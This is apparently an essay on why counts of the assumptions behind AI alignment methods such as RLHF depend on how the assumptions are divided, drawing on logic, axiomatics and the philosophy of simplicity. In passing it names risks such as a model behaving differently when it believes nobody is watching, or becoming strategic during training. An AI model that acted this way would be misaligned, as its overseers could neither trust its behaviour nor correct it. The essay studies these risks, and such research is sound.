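# Individuating assumptions: why counts of what an alignment method presupposes depend on granularity

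## Why alignment proposals are compared by their assumptions

An alignment method is a procedure meant to make an AI system pursue what its developers intend. Researchers have proposed many, but nobody has shown that any of them will keep working on systems far more capable than people. So each proposal comes with an argument for why it should work, and that argument rests on assumptions. A common way to compare proposals is to count their assumptions and prefer the one with fewer. But the count depends on who writes the list, since the same claims can be written as two assumptions or ten.

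The most familiar alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People judge a model's answers, and developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those judgments. They then train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Dung and Mai (2025) give the safety rationale in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*: if raters consistently reward harmless behaviour, training makes safer outputs more probable. They add that this relies on the strong assumptions that raters recognise good performance when they see it and that the reward model faithfully represents their preferences. The first assumption becomes doubtful once a system makes statements whose truth no rater can check.

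A method's rationale and assumptions together form a small safety argument, the reasoning its proponents use to try to show that a system built with it will be safe. Older industries write such arguments out at length in a safety case, a document that explains why a system is acceptably safe to use in a given setting and cites the evidence. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the formal safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and find it now in the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also complain that the AI versions concentrate on the moment of deployment, whereas an aerospace engineer would argue from design decisions made throughout development. If they are right, the AI versions probably omit many assumptions about training.

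Engineers who draw safety arguments as diagrams have a symbol for an assumption. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". In the standard's example, a team argues that a system is safe because the team has eliminated every hazard, assuming that it has identified all credible hazards. If the team missed one, the system can still kill someone even if every statement about the known hazards is true. An assumption is therefore a claim that the safety argument needs but does not establish. Some researchers plan their work around such claims. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, Jacob Pfau described breaking an alignment safety case down into the assumptions, experiments and new methods it would require.

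### Needed, believed and tacit

Comparisons of alignment methods should concern only the assumptions each method's argument needs, not everything its proponent believes. Someone who proposes RLHF may also think that human-level AI is decades away, or that language models have no feelings. Those beliefs don't affect whether the reasoning about raters and reward models succeeds, so they don't belong on its list of assumptions. *Unstated Premises* (Burke, 1985) takes two terms for this distinction from the philosopher Robert Ennis. "Used" assumptions are the unstated reasons a person actually relied on, and finding them means explaining that person's behaviour. "Needed" assumptions are the propositions required to make the argument a good one, whether or not anyone had them in mind.

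An argument's unstated assumptions are hard to identify because, as Burke points out, when a conclusion does not strictly follow from the stated premises, infinitely many sets of extra premises would make it follow. One premise that always works is "if the premises are true, the conclusion is true." For RLHF, it would be "if raters consistently reward harmless behaviour, the trained system will be safe." Adding this premise makes the argument valid but does not help a critic find its weak spot. Few writers think it is generally the best premise to add, yet Burke found that the rules he examined from Ennis and others either allowed it or excluded it without a good reason.

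Philosophers dispute whether arguments have logically necessary unstated assumptions. Stephen Norris and Ennis told teachers not to ask for them, on the grounds that there are none. Plumer (1999), in *Necessary Assumptions*, defends criteria for identifying them and notes that the LSAT and the GRE are designed on the presumption that candidates can do so. To compare alignment methods, it is enough to fix one written version of each method's safety argument and identify the assumptions that version needs, though another version of the argument for the same method may need different ones.

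Some needed assumptions are stated: the author writes them down. Others are tacit, often because they are so ordinary in science and engineering that nobody notices making them. Adam Shimi, then a researcher at the alignment company Conjecture, collected six of these in Conjecture's *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*:

- Boundedness: the quantities that matter have limits, and one can estimate them. A bridge designer knows roughly what loads to expect. Shimi saw no useful limit on how strongly a future AI system might act on the world.
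- Direct access: researchers can experiment on the thing they are worried about. When Shimi wrote, it did not yet exist.
- Iteration: it is safe to fail and try again, as the Apollo engineers did with engines that blew up on the test stand.
- Relaxed ergodicity: averaging over what a system might do now gives a good estimate of what it will do later. A system that pushes hard towards unlikely outcomes breaks this.
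- Closedness: one can study the phenomenon apart from its surroundings. Computer security has standard counterexamples, such as attacks that exploit a chip's power consumption.
- The "Newtonian" assumption: if you push on the system, it responds in a simple and predictable way. Cancer cells often don't. Block one signalling pathway and they may adapt by way of another.

Conjecture believed that all six assumptions fail by default in alignment. Shimi wanted people to argue about the assumptions even if they disagreed with that view, because he feared that people would otherwise never consider them. He also observed that the assumptions fail together. If the damage has no bound, nobody can call a first failed attempt safe, so iteration isn't safe either. Without safe iteration, it is risky to wait until there is a real system to experiment on.

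Tacit assumptions already make a count of stated assumptions unreliable. A proposal that states three assumptions may need more in total than one that states eight, if the second proposal's author looked harder for them.

### The case from computer security

The preference for few assumptions gets much of its standing in alignment from computer security, and particularly from *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue that Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2017. In it, a security professional named Coral tries to explain her work to Amber, a philanthropist, mainly through the example of a computer that has to check passwords.

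The obvious way to check passwords is to store them all in a file and compare what each user types with the stored copy. An attacker who reads the file then has every password. A cautious programmer hides the file in a protected part of the disk. Amber proposes also encrypting the file and hiding the key somewhere else, so that a thief has to steal two things. Coral asks why she wouldn't hide seven keys in seven places. Amber feels that this would be silly but can't say why. Coral explains that the thefts are not independent. Somebody who has managed to read two hidden places has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and then the other five won't stop them. Also, an attacker might trick a system that can decrypt its own passwords into doing so.

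A professional has the computer store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to turn back into it. At login, the computer hashes whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copies the file gets nothing that the login screen will accept.

With any of Amber's measures, the designer still has to assume that no attacker can get at the secret. Hashing removes that assumption but adds one about the hash function. Coral calls imagining attacks and blocking them "ordinary paranoia". The rarer skill is to treat a system's security as depending on a story about why it is safe, to ask which parts of the story could be wrong, and to rest that story "on as few assumptions as possible". She would still make the file hard to read, in case somebody has secretly broken the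 hash.

Outside the dialogue, Yudkowsky applies the same thinking to AI. When someone told him that an AI system was unlikely to become more powerful very quickly, he replied that it should not be the designer's job to guess the speed. He said the system should measure its own improvement and, if it improves by more than a set amount, suspend itself until a programmer has checked it. The design then no longer depends on the guess.

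Coral also limits the maxim herself, saying that "it's better to use two true assumptions than one false assumption". People who repeat the advice to make few assumptions tend to keep some version of this limit. The LessWrong wiki entry *Security Mindset*, as edited in 2022, recommends few assumptions because each is "an additional chance to be wrong", and it also requires each one to be very certain. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski (2022) similarly writes that a good safety argument states its assumptions clearly, makes each as plausible as possible, keeps them few, reasons soundly from them, and ends in a guarantee worth having.

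The reason is sound as far as it goes, and a little probability shows how far that is. For any two claims A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

Adding an assumption to a list can never raise the probability that the whole list is true, and it usually lowers it. Five independent assumptions, each 90% likely, are all true with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%; for ten the figure is about 35%. But this rule only applies when the longer list contains the shorter one. Otherwise the longer list can be more likely to be true, which is Coral's caveat. For example, two independent assumptions at 95% each are both true about 90% of the time, which is much better than a single assumption at 60%. Independence is also doubtful in this field, as Coral's seven keys and Shimi's six assumptions both illustrate.

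Demski also suggests a measure of redundancy, the "safety margin", which is the number of assumptions that can fail while at least one complete argument for safety still holds. Suppose there are three assumptions and three arguments, each using a different pair. If any one assumption fails, the argument that doesn't use it still holds, so the margin is one. He warns that such numbers are easy to inflate. A paper could claim a margin of six without containing any argument that a careful reader would accept.

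A commenter under the post objected to this style of reasoning. He argued that critics who reject a proposal because it makes an uncertain assumption may push research in strange directions, when an experiment could have settled whether the assumption holds. His example was whether a system trained first by imitation will come to model its own training process in detail, and he thought current work could greatly reduce that uncertainty. Demski answered that a proposal's defender is free to make exactly this reply. The exchange weakens the preference for few assumptions as a guide to what to study next, but not as a standard for plans that have to work as they stand.

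### Putting the assumptions in a table

In an online discussion of whether computer-checked proofs could help with alignment, one commenter proposed comparing alignment approaches in a table, with the approaches as rows and the assumptions they need as columns. His sample entry was the assumption that pure self-supervised learning (training a model to predict parts of its data from other parts) does not produce strategic behaviour. He granted that this was almost certainly not justifiable in the real world but thought it a useful starting point. He wanted to rank the approaches by how well grounded their assumptions were in aggregate, rather than by how many they made, and to make progress by replacing broad assumptions with better grounded ones. He did not explain how to do the aggregating, and any method requires deciding what should count as a separate column.

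Dung and Mai have built a similar table, with seven alignment methods as rows and seven failure modes as columns. A failure mode is a condition in which a method has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. A safety argument for a method has to assume that its failure modes will not occur, so each bad mark in the table corresponds to an assumption. RLHF gets five bad marks out of seven. Dung and Mai call two methods, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, promising on paper because they have "the lowest number of failure modes". Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals, has one bad mark and two cells marked unclear. Iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into pieces for weaker AI systems and trains stronger ones on the results, has two bad marks. Representation engineering, which edits a model's internal representations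 of concepts such as honesty, also has two, but Dung and Mai do not call it promising.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Their conclusions depend partly on the count, but they also weigh the cost of each method, and they would often prefer a method that fails in different circumstances from the others over one that fails less often.

### What is one assumption?

One claim *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "the shop is closed all weekend" entails "the shop is closed on Sunday". Two claims are *logically equivalent* if they are true in exactly the same possible cases, as with "Anna is taller than Ben" and "Ben is shorter than Anna". A *conjunction* is a single claim made by joining two claims with "and". It is true only if both parts are, so "it is cold and it is raining" is false on a cold, dry day.

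Dung and Mai's table has one column for "extreme or discontinuous AI capability development", but it could as easily have had two. Assuming that this will not happen means assuming both that capabilities will not become extreme and that they will not arrive in sudden jumps. RLHF gets a bad mark in that column because people cannot judge a system far beyond their own skills; Dung and Mai say that jumps are not especially relevant to it. A variant that uses AI feedback instead of human feedback gets the same mark because of the jumps.

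Other lists could also have been counted differently. Shimi mentions in a footnote that he split one of his assumptions in two while writing, so his list of six nearly had five. Near the end of the MIRI dialogue, Coral refines the statement that nobody can guess a password into two assumptions, that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy (it is as hard to guess as one of about a quadrillion equally likely strings) and that no attacker gets more than a trillion tries. She then splits the second into three, about the delay between attempts, how long the attacker keeps going and the number of simultaneous connections, which makes four assumptions in place of the original one. Amber asks how to know when to stop, and Coral tells her to continue until the statements describe neutral facts, without mentioning anyone succeeding or failing. This advice is about how to word assumptions, and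 it doesn't settle how many the password system depended on all along.

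## How one assumption becomes many, and many become one

Whether there is a correct number of assumptions depends on whether "assumption" supplies a unit for counting. In §54 of *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), the logician Gottlob Frege wrote that a concept supplies a unit only if it "isolates what falls under it in a definite manner" and "does not permit any arbitrary division of it into parts".

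### Horses and red things

Frege's example of a concept that passes his test is "letters in the word 'three'". It separates the t from the h, and no part of the t is itself a letter in the word. "Horse" passes too, since half a horse is not a horse. "Red" fails because if you cut a red blanket in half, you have two red things, and if you cut again you have four, with nothing in the concept to determine where the division ends. Peter Geach thought Frege should have concluded that one cannot even begin to count red things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sortals*, others think that people can count them, but that the only correct answers are "none" and "infinitely many".

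Frege noticed that a number belongs to a concept, not to the physical stuff being counted. The same pile of cardboard can be counted as one pack or as fifty-two cards. Both counts are correct because "pack" and "card" specify different units.

Suppose the safety argument for RLHF depends on the claim that raters recognise good performance when they see it. Then it also depends on each weaker claim this entails, for example that raters recognise good performance in short answers, or in long answers, or in answers in French, or in answers in French about medicine. The argument establishes none of these, so each part of the original assumption is itself an assumption.

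"Numbered item on Shimi's list" does pass Frege's test, and there are six such items. But that count is a fact about what Shimi wrote, and it would also be a fact about alignment only if something other than the writer's choice determined where one item ends and the next begins.

Koslicki (1997), in *Isolation and Non-Arbitrary Division*, points out that people count the steps in a proof and the amendments to a constitution as easily as they count moons, so the trouble with counting assumptions isn't that they are abstract. She also shows that Frege's test has exceptions. People count line segments, although a line segment can be divided anywhere into shorter ones. They don't count "furniture", only pieces of it, although half a chair is not usually furniture. And some things divide into more of the same kind only at certain places. A building can consist of smaller buildings, but a window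 is not one of them. So divisibility alone does not prove that assumptions have no correct number. Like buildings, they may divide only at a few natural boundaries, and to find out, one has to look at how the division works.

### Splitting with an "if"

Merging assumptions means replacing several with a single one that is true exactly when all of them are. The easiest way is to join them with "and", which can reduce any finite list to one assumption. Splitting an assumption means replacing it with several that are together logically equivalent to it. Neither operation changes the cases in which the whole list is true.

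Splitting is nearly as easy. Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, gave a recipe for it while working on a different problem. He wanted to say that science improves our understanding by reducing the number of independent laws we have to accept. Newton's mechanics, for instance, replaces separate laws about gases, falling bodies and planets. But someone could also reduce the number by joining the old laws with "and", which explains nothing. Friedman saw that it was unclear "what counts as one law and what counts as two". Nor could he reply that the joined sentence was really several laws because it was equivalent to several independent ones. Any claim S is equivalent to the pair

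- P
- if P, then S

where P is any claim that S entails.

To check this, suppose that S is true. Then P is true, because S entails it, and "if P, then S" is true, because S is. In the other direction, P and "if P, then S" together give S. (The "if" is the logician's, which makes the sentence false only when P is true and S is false.)

Let S be the claim that raters recognise good performance on every task, and let P be the claim that they recognise it on tasks they could do themselves. The pair is then:

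- Raters recognise good performance on tasks they could do themselves.
- If they recognise it on those tasks, they recognise it on every task.

The two items together are true in exactly the same cases as the original sentence, even though the second looks like a respectable assumption about generalisation that a careful author might list separately. P could equally have been about short answers or answers in English. S itself gives no reason to divide it in one place rather than another, so it doesn't separate into ready-made parts as a building does.

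Friedman added that one can reach any finite number of items. Roche and Sober, in *Explanation = unification?*, illustrate this with the laws of mechanics, M, which they take to entail both the Boyle-Charles law for gases, B, and Galileo's law of falling bodies, G. They write M as a list of two (B; if B, then M), as a list of three by adding G, and as a list of four by adding "if G, then M". The lists are all equivalent to M, but the longer two contain padding. B and "if B, then M" already give M, and M entails G, so adding G changes nothing. A list of three without padding would be:

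- B
- if B, then G
- if B and G, then M

None of these follows from the other two if B does not entail G and if B and G together do not entail M. Inserting further consequences of M before the last step makes the list longer.

### From one to seven

With a fixed, finite set of possible cases, it is possible to prove exactly how long or short a list can be. Take three yes-or-no claims about RLHF:

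- A: the raters recognise good performance when they see it.
- B: the reward model represents their preferences faithfully.
- C: the trained system behaves in use as it did in training.

If A, B and C can each be true or false whatever the others are, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible cases. A claim excludes the cases in which it is false. "A and B and C" is true in one case, so it excludes the other seven.

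A list is irredundant if no item follows from the others together. How many items can such a list have if the whole list is equivalent to "A and B and C"?

1. Between them, the items must exclude exactly those seven cases.
2. An item follows from the others when they already exclude every case that it excludes. So in an irredundant list, each item must exclude at least one case that no other item excludes.
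3. Two items cannot share such a case, and there are only seven cases available. The list therefore has at most seven items. It has at least one, because an empty list excludes nothing.
4. Every length in between is possible. Divide the seven cases into as many groups as you want items. For each group, write the claim that the actual case is not in that group. Each item then excludes its own group and nothing else, so none of them is redundant.

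The list can therefore have any length from one to seven. A one-item list has the single assumption "A and B and C", while a three-item list has A, B and C as separate assumptions. A seven-item list has one assumption for each excluded case, and all seven are in the last column of the table.

| A | B | C | Excluded in the list of three by | Excluded in the list of seven by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
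| true | true | true | nothing | nothing |
| true | true | false | C | If A and B, then C |
| true | false | true | B | If A and C, then B |
| false | true | true | A | If B and C, then A |
| true | false | false | B, C | If A, then B or C |
| false | true | false | A, C | If B, then A or C |
| false | false | true | A, B | If C, then A or B |
| false | false | false | A, B, C | A or B or C |

Some items in the list of seven are odd things to assume, but not all are. A proponent of RLHF might say, "If the raters recognise good performance and the reward model is faithful, then the system behaves in use as it did in training." These three lists are also not the only ones. There are 877 ways to divide seven cases into groups, and each gives a different list. The list A; B; C is not among the 877, because its items overlap.

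For n such claims joined together, the longest irredundant list has 2ⁿ − 1 items, which for ten claims is 1,023.

The same arithmetic applies to Dung and Mai's table of alignment methods. If each of its seven failure modes can be present or absent, and every combination is possible, there are 128 cases. RLHF assumes that five of the failure modes are absent, and these five assumptions are all true in 4 cases and exclude 124. Scientist AI's one assumption excludes 64, leaving aside the two cells marked unclear. A hostile author could therefore write RLHF's five assumptions as one and Scientist AI's one assumption as 64, without including redundant assumptions or changing what either method needs. A list of 64 would fool nobody, but few readers would notice if one assumption were written as two.

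The upper limit also depends on how many cases the author distinguishes. Adding a fourth yes-or-no question D, such as whether the system will be connected to the internet, gives sixteen cases. "A and B and C" is true in two of them and excludes fourteen, so the longest irredundant list doubles to fourteen items, although the claim has nothing to do with the internet. In Coral's password example, there is no upper limit on the number of items into which one can split the assumption that no attacker gets more than a trillion tries. One can split it into "no attacker gets between one and two trillion tries" and "no attacker gets more than two trillion", then split the latter in the same way, and so on. This is why Friedman could speak of any finite number.

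Koslicki points out that water can't be divided forever into smaller amounts of water, because a glass of it contains hydrogen atoms, which are not water. If the set of cases is fixed, assumptions also have smallest parts, each of which excludes a single case. But unlike the water molecule, whose makeup chemists discovered, these parts depend on which cases the person listing the assumptions decides to distinguish.

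### Axioms

Mathematicians write their assumptions down as axioms and have exact rules for what follows from them. Their lists vary in length too.

Boolean algebra is the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". One can express all three with a single operation, the Sheffer stroke, where x|y means "not both x and y". Henry Sheffer published axioms for it in 1913, which McCune, Veroff and colleagues (2002), in *Short Single Axioms for Boolean Algebra*, give as three equations:

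- (x|x)|(x|x) = x
- x|(y|(y|y)) = x|x
- (x|(y|z))|(x|(y|z)) = ((y|y)|x)|((z|z)|x)

Carew Meredith got by with two equations in 1969. McCune and colleagues then proved that one is enough:

- (x|((y|x)|x))|(y|(z|x)) = y

Their theorem-proving program, Otter, derived Sheffer's three equations from this one in 66 steps. They also proved that no shorter equation is sufficient. A different single axiom of the same length is ((a·b)·c)·(a·((a·c)·a)) = c, where the dot stands for the stroke. Wolfram, in *Who Can Understand the Proof?*, dates his discovery of it to 29 January 2000.

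This single axiom has fifteen symbols, not counting brackets, while Sheffer's three equations have forty-three in total. Merging them made the axioms shorter as well as fewer, although a general method for merging equations, published in 1973, can produce axioms with tens of millions of symbols. Nobody reading the single equation could pick out three parts corresponding to the originals, so a merged assumption need not be written as a conjunction of the old ones.

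Even the count for Sheffer's original system varies. The title of his paper, as listed in the bibliography of *Johnson's axioms revisited* (2025), refers to five independent postulates. The list of three equations omits two of them, that there are at least two elements and that combining any two elements gives an element of the system. Algebraists today usually don't require the first and treat the second as part of what "operation" means.

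Other standard algebraic structures besides Boolean algebra also have single axioms. *A Spectrum of Applications of Automated Reasoning* records them for groups and lattices. *Investigations into Proof Structures* (2023) describes how, in 1925, Alfred Tarski replaced the usual three axioms for the logic of "if … then" with one. His technique for combining axioms produced very long ones, and Jan Łukasiewicz found the shortest single axiom in 1936.

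In *A single axiom for Boolean algebra*, an online discussion of these results, Burris (2025) mentions a theorem of Tarski's that closely resembles the result about one to seven. If a theory with one operation has an irredundant list of two equations and another of nine, it also has irredundant lists of every length in between. Burris adds that a single equation suffices for almost every finite structure with one operation, meaning that the proportion approaches 100% as the structures get larger.

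A few need more than one equation. Bruno Le Floch, replying to Burris, showed that no single equation is enough for the operation that takes the smaller of two numbers, each 0 or 1. This limit exists because an equation cannot contain "and", so algebraists who want to merge two equations have to find a third that is equivalent to both together. People who write safety arguments in English can merge any two assumptions by putting "and" between them.

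ZFC, the standard system of axioms for set theory, is a more extreme example. It includes schemas, which are patterns that yield a separate axiom for every formula. It therefore has infinitely many axioms, but textbooks fit it on a page by printing each schema as one item. As the mailing-list post *Finite axiomatizations extending ZFC* explains, Richard Montague proved in the late 1950s that no consistent finite list in the same language yields all of ZFC's axioms. Any such list could prove the consistency of each finite part of itself. Since the whole list is finite, it would prove its own consistency, which Kurt Gödel had shown no consistent theory of this strength can do.

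Von Neumann–Bernays–Gödel set theory (NBG) avoids this by enlarging the language to cover classes as well as sets. A class is a collection that may be too big to be a set, such as the collection of all sets. With classes available, finitely many axioms are enough, and they can be joined with "and" into a single axiom. nLab's *von Neumann–Bernays–Gödel set theory* describes NBG as a conservative extension of ZFC, which means that the two systems prove exactly the same statements about sets. This isn't merging in the strict sense, because NBG also makes claims about classes. But a system with infinitely many axioms and a system with one have the same consequences for sets.

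Mathematicians have mostly stayed with ZFC, which has infinitely many axioms. On the same mailing list, Matthew Frank asked why, given that they generally prefer finitely many. Taranovsky (2004), in *AXIOM SCHEMATA*, answered that ZFC has a useful property called reflexivity, which no theory with finitely many axioms, such as NBG, can have.

### Does independence fix the number?

Requiring the items on a list to be independent removes padding but doesn't settle the count. It reduces the list "A; B; A and B" to two items and removes Roche and Sober's extra G. But each of the lists of one, three and seven has no redundant items, so all three meet the requirement. Friedman rejected logical independence as a way of counting laws for this reason, and proposed asking instead whether people could have separate grounds for accepting each one.

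Mathematicians also have a stricter notion: a list is *completely independent* if every combination of true and false among its items is possible. The bibliography of *Johnson's axioms revisited* includes a paper by Taylor that reworks Sheffer's five postulates to meet this standard. The list of seven fails it because each item is false in only one case, so no two can be false together. Suppose a completely independent list of k items excludes the same seven cases. Its items have 2ᵏ combinations of true and false, and every combination except "all true" must occur in a different excluded case. So 2ᵏ − 1 can be at most seven, and k can be at most three.

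That is a real restriction, but it still leaves lists of one, two (A; B and C) and three. It doesn't single out A; B; C among the lists of three either. Here is another that passes:

- A
- A and B are either both true or both false
- B and C are either both true or both false

If all three items are true, then so are A, B and C, and every combination of true and false among the items is possible. Adding the irrelevant question D doesn't raise the limit this time, because four items require 2⁴ − 1 = 15 excluded cases and there are only 14. Adding a fifth question raises the limit to four items, because 28 cases are then excluded.

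Someone might mean statistical independence, where learning that one assumption is true doesn't change the probability of the others. Independence justifies multiplying probabilities, as with the five assumptions at 90% that are all true about 59% of the time. Friedman's pair, P and "If P, then S", isn't independent in this sense. Suppose that S is 60% likely and P is 80% likely. "If P, then S" is false only when P is true and S is false, which has a probability of 20%, so it is 80% likely. Multiplying 80% by 80% gives 64%, but the probability that both are true is 60%. The product is too high whenever P is less than certain and more likely than S.

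But statistical independence does not limit merging. Joining two of the five assumptions gives one assumption at 81%, still independent of the other three. The list now has four items, and the product is still 59%. Merging can continue until only one assumption is left, at 59%.

Another way out would be to count kinds of assumption instead of individual ones. Metaphysicians have tried something similar with undefined terms. Some prefer theories with fewer of them, which forces arbitrary choices. Given identity, one can define any two of "is a part of", "is a proper part of" and "overlaps" from the third, so a theory needs only one of them, but there seems to be no reason to pick one over the others. Many metaphysicians therefore count kinds of terms and treat all three as a single kind. Finocchiaro (2020), in *A Puzzle About Parsimony*, observes that it isn't obvious how to tell one kind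 from another and that people usually go by topic. He still thinks metaphysicians should care more than they do about the number of terms. But sorting assumptions by topic wouldn't settle the number of columns in Dung and Mai's table, because how far AI capabilities go and how suddenly they get there could be one topic or two.

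## Why low counts favour bundled and vague assumptions

An author can shorten a list of assumptions without improving the method. The three assumptions about RLHF were that raters recognise good performance (A), that the reward model represents their preferences faithfully (B), and that the system behaves in use as it did in training (C). An author could reduce this list to one or two items by bundling assumptions, wording them vaguely, generalising them, or leaving some out. Each of these methods affects the assumptions themselves differently.

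### Four ways to shorten a list

Bundling combines claims that could fail separately into one assumption, which lowers the count without reducing what the author assumes. For example, "the training signal is accurate" can be counted as one assumption, but it requires both that raters judge answers well and that the reward model learns to match their judgements. Even if the raters have excellent judgement, the signal will be inaccurate if the reward model has learned to favour long answers.

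Published lists contain bundles too. *Core Assumptions About AGI Development*, an unofficial summary of a safety report by Google DeepMind, gives five assumptions behind the company's approach. One is that developers will keep building the most advanced AI within the current paradigm, which means scaling up computation and data, relying on learning and search, and finding more efficient algorithms. One of these parts could fail while the others hold. For example, efficiency gains could stop while companies keep buying more chips. Listing the three parts separately would give seven assumptions instead of five.

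A vague assumption leaves it unclear which outcomes would make it false. Suppose the author replaces C with "the model generalises as intended", and the finished system then refuses a medical question that a doctor would have answered. It is hard to say whether the assumption has failed, because the developers may never have had any intention about such questions.

DeepMind's fifth assumption, "approximate continuity", is partly vague. As quoted in *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, a critical commentary, it holds roughly that general AI capabilities will not make large discontinuous jumps if inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. DeepMind's example, a jump from current chatbots straight to a system that makes all human economic activity obsolete, would clearly be too large, but it is harder to say whether a jump a tenth of that size would be. The vagueness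 matters because DeepMind uses the assumption to conclude that it can test its approach and catch its mistakes as capabilities improve.

Making an assumption more general can also lower the count, but it increases what is assumed. Suppose an author lists three assumptions, that raters can recognise good programming, good medical advice and good legal advice. Replacing them with "raters recognise good performance on every task" reduces three items to one, but the author now assumes more, because "every task" includes military planning and poetry. This isn't necessarily a fault. Newton's laws are also general, and the claim about raters is clear enough that a single task on which they fail would refute it.

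The border between a general assumption and a bundle isn't sharp. The assumption that raters can judge any task, for example, could hold for programming and fail for law. It helps to ask whether one reason supports all the cases. The assumption is general if the reason given is that checking work is easier than doing it, but closer to a bundle if the reason is that the team happens to employ some programmers, a doctor and a lawyer.

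Finally, the author can leave C out, which makes the list incomplete because the safety argument still depends on it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found an omission in Anthropic's February 2026 argument about the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the argument did not consider that AI could substantially accelerate AI research before fully automating it. Anthropic therefore needed a further assumption, that such acceleration would not happen or would not be dangerous.

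### The incentive

The case against ranking methods by their counts has three premises:

1. The ranking places a method higher if its list of assumptions is shorter.
2. The author of the method chooses how to word the list.
3. Merging two assumptions makes the list one item shorter and leaves what the safety argument presupposes unchanged.

So a method can rise in the ranking without changing. Authors who want their methods to rank well have a reason to merge assumptions, but merging affects the ranking even if no author does it for that reason.

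A method's proponents don't always choose how its assumptions are worded. Dung and Mai used the same seven columns for every method in their table, so the inventors of RLHF could not have improved its score by merging assumptions. But Dung and Mai still had to decide how many columns to use. Taking that choice away from interested parties removes the incentive to merge assumptions and ensures that every method is scored on the same columns, but it doesn't make any particular set of columns correct.

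Vagueness makes a low count easier to defend. A critic can easily split "A and B" into two assumptions that are together equivalent to it. If the assumption is "the model generalises as intended", the critic might split it into behaving well on new topics, under deliberate attack, and when the model has evidence that nobody is watching. The author can reply that the assumption never covered deliberate attacks. Since nobody has settled which outcomes would make the original false, the critic can't show that the split version is equivalent to it. The vague assumption therefore still counts as one, unless the rules require authors to name results that would refute it.

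The ranking also penalises people for studying their own methods. Suppose two teams propose RLHF with the same raters, data and model. One team lists a single assumption, "the training signal is accurate". The other spends six months looking for ways the signal could be wrong, and finds that tired raters approve long answers, that raters with the same training share blind spots, and that the reward model is unreliable on rare topics. For each problem, it adds the assumption that the problem won't be bad enough to matter. The second team understands the method better, but its proposal ranks lower. Coral's password system would also have dropped in the ranking when she refined one assumption into four.

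Multiplying probabilities instead of counting assumptions still favours bundling if readers are equally confident in every item. At 90% each, and assuming independence, a list of one item gets 90% and a list of seven gets about 48%. But if the seven are just the one assumption split up, the original entails all of them. Each must then be at least as likely as the original, and a reader who gives the original 90% can't consistently give less than 90% to all seven being true.

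### "Everything is F"

The philosopher David Lewis showed how far merging can go. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he wanted to distinguish laws of nature from regularities that merely happen to hold, such as that every coin in somebody's pocket is silver. He proposed comparing all the true systems of statements that could be set out from axioms. The best system is the one that best balances simplicity against information, and the laws are the regularities that belong to it. A record of every event in history would be very informative but not at all simple.

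Lewis saw that this proposal fails if people may choose their basic words freely. Take any system S, and introduce a predicate F that applies to everything in a world where S is true and to nothing in any other world. Then S is equivalent to a single axiom:

- Everything is F.

For RLHF, let S be A, B and C together. Everything is F if all three are true, and nothing is F if any of them is false. RLHF then needs only one assumption, "Everything is F", which is three words long and doesn't contain an "and".

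This was a serious problem for Lewis, because a system could then be simple without leaving out any information. The best system could include every truth and still have only one short axiom. Every regularity would then be a law, including the one about the coins.

Nobody proposes an alignment method on the grounds that everything is F, but "this method works" is a similar assumption. "Works" stands for whatever has to go right, and a reader can't recover A, B and C from it. But while "everything is F" is equivalent to the three assumptions together, "this method works" is weaker, provided that the three imply that the system will be safe, because the method could also work for some unrelated reason. An author who assumes only that the method works therefore assumes less than one who lists A, B and C, but no longer gives an argument. The assumption is just the conclusion, much like the all-purpose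 premise that Burke found hard to exclude.

Lewis's remedy was to let the basic words in the axioms refer only to what he called perfectly natural properties. These make things resemble one another and are relevant to what things can cause. Physics discovers such properties, and Lewis suggested the "colours" of quarks as an example. F doesn't qualify, because a rater and Jupiter don't resemble each other merely by being in a world where RLHF's assumptions are true.

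The remedy has problems. Plate (2016) points out in *Logically Simple Properties and Relations* that Lewis never gave an official analysis of perfect naturalness and was apparently willing to leave it undefined, which invites the charge that the idea is obscure. Plate suggests using logically simple properties instead, which he defines using more familiar notions such as negation and conjunction. Lewis also admitted that nobody had solved the problem of measuring how simple a formulation is, even with the vocabulary fixed. Counting axioms doesn't work, because people can still join several natural axioms into one with "and".

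For alignment, the restriction would exclude far too much. Lewis doubted that even colours and ripeness were genuine universals, so "rater", "preference" and "good performance" would not qualify either, and nobody will restate A in the language of particle physics. As a milder restriction, the people comparing methods could agree on a glossary and ban words such as "works", "aligned" and "intended". Coral's advice to stop only at neutral facts is a rule of this kind. Such a rule would exclude "this method works", but somebody would have to choose the glossary, and bundled assumptions written in approved words would still be allowed.

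Harman (1988), in *The Simplest Hypothesis*, ran into the same difficulty with formulas. His example has four data points that fit F(X) = 2X. They also fit

F(X) = 2X + (X − 1)(X − 3)(X − 4)(X − 9),

because the added part is zero at all four points. The second formula looks more complicated, but anyone can introduce a symbol, $, for the whole operation and write it as F(X) = 2$X. Harman argued that there is no objective way to tell when an expression is an abbreviation, so counting symbols won't work, even if the symbols are ones in somebody's head.

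Harman proposed counting the steps a person needs in order to use the hypothesis. Finding 2$7 still requires working through the long formula to get −130, whereas 2 × 7 is immediate. This deals well with "everything is F", since nobody can conclude anything about reward models from it without first unpacking F. It deals less well with "this method works", because Harman made simplicity relative to a person's interests, and somebody who only wants to conclude that the system will be safe can do so in one step. The assumption scores badly only for people who want to connect it with evidence about raters and reward models.

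### One parameter and one axiom

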